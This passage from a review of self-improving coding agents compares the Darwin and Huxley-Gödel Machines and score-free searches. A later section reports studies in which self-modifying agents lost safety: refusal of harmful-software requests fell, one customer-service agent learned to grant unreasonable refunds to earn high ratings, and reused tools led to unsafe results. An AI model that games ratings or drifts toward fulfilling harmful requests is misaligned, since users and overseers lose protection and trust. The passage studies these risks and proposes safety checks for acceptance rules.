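Even a score that is accurate and safe from tampering measures only how well an agent does its tasks now. It doesn't measure how good the agent's later versions will be or whether its self-modifications have made it less safe.

### Why a good coder may be a poor parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives agents with higher coding scores more chances to produce new versions. This assumes that an agent that is better at fixing bugs is also better at improving itself, since both jobs consist of editing code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants become. For example, an edit might solve five more tasks but leave the agent's code so tangled that later edits break it.

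They propose judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. With V again standing for true performance, an agent's clade metaproductivity is

CMP(a) = E[ highest V among a and its descendants when the search ends ]

They prove that a system that knew this value could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, as long as only the final agent counts, tests are repeatable and proofs cost nothing. In practice, nobody knows it in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the test results so far:

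estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children solve 24 and 21. Agent B solves 24, but its children solve 30 and 33. A has the higher score, 50% against 40%, but B's clade, which is B and its children together, solves 48% of its tasks against 42% for A's. The estimate for an agent without children is its own score, so the method is no better at identifying a promising newcomer than the ordinary rule of ranking agents by their own scores.

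Each step of the search either tests one agent on one task or creates a new agent. To choose a parent, the program draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that its results make plausible, then picks the clade with the highest draw. Clades with few results have wide ranges, so the program sometimes picks them. It adds agents only while their number is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. With 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

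### How well the clade estimate works

After each search, Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared the predictions for each agent with the highest score that any of its descendants had reached. For the clade estimate, they left out the agent's own results and the branch with the best descendant, so the prediction didn't contain the answer. The table gives the correlations, first with each agent weighted by the number of tests behind its prediction and then unweighted:

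| Search | Predictor | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | agent's own score | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | agent's own score | 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | clade estimate | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.87 |

An agent's own score carries some information, but the clade estimate predicted better in every column. The comparison favours the clade estimate because it uses results from other descendants, which don't exist yet when a loop has to decide about a new agent. The rows also come from different searches with different agents. A score based on few tests is noisy, which lowers its correlation with anything, even if true performance is a good guide.

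The benchmark results are closer. All three methods had a budget of 800 tests and started from an agent that solved 40.0% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and SICA, which ran into repeated errors, 50.0%. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. On both benchmarks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only about two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could easily be chance.

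The savings in computing are much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 compared with 2,385 on Polyglot. Since both ran the same number of tests, at least part of the saving comes from scheduling. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job whenever a processor is free, instead of waiting for a new agent to finish all its tests.

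A later comparison by some of the same researchers fits this reading. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran both systems three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The Huxley-Gödel Machine averaged 88.3% and took 16 hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 86.7% and took 43 hours. With a different language model and one run each, the Darwin Gödel Machine was slightly ahead.

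### Inheriting good tools or making better edits

High-scoring agents could have good descendants because they make better edits or because they pass on their tools. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to separate these explanations. On SWE-bench, a parent that scored 10 points higher had children that scored about 6.5 points higher. But the change in score from parent to child didn't grow with the parent's score, so the better coders apparently didn't make better edits. Letting agents edit themselves did help, by raising the share of new agents that still worked.

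*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested parents more directly, using one fixed procedure to make three modified copies of each agent in four groups of four. The highest-scoring agent's copies did not have the largest average gain in any group, but this would happen by chance 32% of the time, and high scorers have less room to improve. The selection rules of three existing systems picked the parent whose copies gained most 56% to 60% of the time on coding tasks, but only 9% to 18% of the time on bank customer service tasks, where a random choice would succeed 25% of the time.

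The parent whose children improve most isn't always the best choice. If an agent scores 60% and its children gain 2 points, they score 62%, which is better than the 50% scored by children who gain 10 points over a parent at 40%.

A rising score can't show that a system has become better at improving itself, because the agent that makes the edits and the agent that receives them change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a test that separates the two. An early and a late version of the system each modify the same starting agent with the same budget, and an evaluator compares the results. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four made this comparison.

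### Searching without task scores

If scores are an imperfect guide, a search for better agents might do without them. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, tool calls, errors and code changes, and then edits a copy of itself. The edited copy carries out the next session. It may check that its code works, but it never sees a benchmark task or a score. Two lines of agents run for ten generations and share their records. One is instructed to add abilities, and the other to adapt better when a plan fails.

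In one session, for example, an agent had trouble reading a long record, so it wrote a text-search tool. A later version of the agent used it to find related code while fixing a bug.

Yang and colleagues ran one search with GPT-5.6 models and one with DeepSeek V4 models, then tested the last agent of each line:

| Benchmark | GPT: start | GPT: two final agents | DeepSeek: start | DeepSeek: two final agents |
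|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

One DeepSeek agent gained 5.0 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and cut costs by 38.5% on the tasks that both it and the original solved. That gain is only three tasks, and the other DeepSeek agent solved one fewer than before. The 12 results together are stronger evidence, since ten improved and only one got worse. Across all 269 tasks, the four agents gained between 1.5 and 6.3 points. If the old and new versions get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of each gain is about 2.7 points.

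SelfSearch also did about as well as two searches guided by scores, and it cost less, at $4.03 with DeepSeek compared with $7.90 and $8.59. But those searches scored each candidate on only ten tasks. For an agent that solves 80% of tasks, a ten-task score has a standard error of nearly 13 points, so the comparison shows only that editing records can be as useful as a very noisy score.

Ren, Rong and colleagues got larger gains with ELITE, a system that also uses no task scores. In each round, it makes seven separate edits to the same agent, reads the resulting code and combines the ideas that fit together. Over three runs, this raised the average score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines did slightly better on those tasks, which they had used for selection, but ELITE did better on two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, ELITE's score rose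 from 64.0% to 73.3%, while the other two stayed within about a point of the starting score. This fits the earlier finding that repeated selection on one benchmark can favour edits that help mainly on that benchmark.

One ELITE run suggests why a search can succeed without scores. In the first round that changed the agent, six of the seven edits raised its score from 60% to between 77% and 83%, according to tests run afterwards. When nearly every edit helps, it matters little which one the search chooses. But the seventh edit reduced the score to 3%, so a loop that adopted a single untested edit could ruin its agent. ELITE's automatic checks that the program still runs were also essential. Without them, the final score averaged 59.4%.

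In the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection seems to have mattered much more. In a simulation of its SWE-bench search using edits whose average effect was zero, the best agent typically reached 51%, close to the real 50%. Because the simulation used the spread of real edits from the same run, it shows only that selection alone could explain the rise. Newer models may propose better edits, in which case a search needs fewer scores to make progress. Its users still need a final test to find out whether an agent improved and which one to use.

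### Safety losses in loops that scored only the task

An agent can also get better at its task while becoming more willing to do harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in systems that change their model weights, memory, tools or workflow (the fixed sequence of steps in which an agent works). None of these systems included safety in its score.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down strategies that had worked. In the workflow experiment, the workflow-search system AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved ordinary coding problems. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write harmful software:

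| What changed | Requests refused, before → after | Harmful requests fulfilled, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. The memory result is harder to interpret because the comparison was with an agent that had no memory, so any long text about coding might have made the model refuse less. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, so how the model used its memories explains part of the drop in refusals.

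An agent with memory can also learn a bad habit from a single event. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

To test the tools agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that invited them to write a tool, then a similar task with a hidden risk. One risky task was to unpack an archive that might overwrite files outside its folder. Across eight models, 65.5% of these cases ended unsafely. The study didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool each time, so this figure doesn't show how much harm came from reusing tools.

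Training models on coding tasks they had made up themselves reduced safety in every model tested, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline with two self-training methods and three model families, whose refusal rates fell by about 25 points within 500 steps. These experiments show that safety can decline when nobody checks it, but they do not show how often a loop with a safety check would accept such changes.

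### Acceptance rules with several conditions

A loop could combine the test score with safety and cost in a weighted sum, as SICA does with cost and speed. But a large gain in coding could then make up for a loss of safety. Setting a separate condition for each measure prevents this. For example, the loop might promote a candidate only if it solves more tasks, refuses at least as many harmful requests, and costs at most 10% more per task.

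Each condition needs its own data. The coding tests already record what each run costs, but they contain no harmful requests, so 10,000 more bug reports would reveal nothing about refusals. Each condition also adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the limits for automatic rollback. With ten independent checks at a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless change fails at least one with probability

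1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Higher alarm limits reduce this problem but miss more harmful changes. Suppose the incumbent refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a check on 200 requests raises an alarm if the candidate fails to refuse 16 or more. The false-alarm rate is 4.4%, and the check detects a fall in the refusal rate to 90% about 86% of the time. To keep the total false-alarm rate of ten such checks below 5%, the limit has to rise to 20, and each check then detects the same fall only about 53% of the time. Restoring the lost sensitivity requires more requests in each of the ten checks.

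The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, since a check with five requests would hardly ever raise one. A stricter rule requires evidence that the candidate is not much worse. If each condition has at most a 5% chance of passing a candidate that violates it, the whole rule has at most a 5% chance of promoting a candidate that violates any of them, because the candidate would have to pass the condition it violates. But good candidates often fail this rule. A test needs about 730 requests to have an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged refusal rate of 95% hasn't fallen by more than 2 points. If a rule has ten independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of passing a candidate that meets it, a candidate that meets all ten would pass the whole rule only 11% of the time.

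Adding conditions to an acceptance rule can make it reject the best candidate. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues replayed the acceptance decisions of 16 searches. The original rules had kept the best candidate in 15 of them, but a rule that required a higher average score and limited losses on individual tasks kept it in only six. Part of the difference arises because that rule kept fewer candidates overall.

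A limit on lost tasks addresses a real problem. All 16 final agents in the same study lost some tasks that the original agent had solved at least once in eight attempts. One agent raised its average success rate by 5.2 points while gaining 13 tasks and losing ten. Some of these changes are due to chance, because an unchanged agent would also solve a slightly different set of tasks if it tried again. Eight of the 11 agents with a higher success rate also cost more per attempt, which a rule based only on the score would not have counted.
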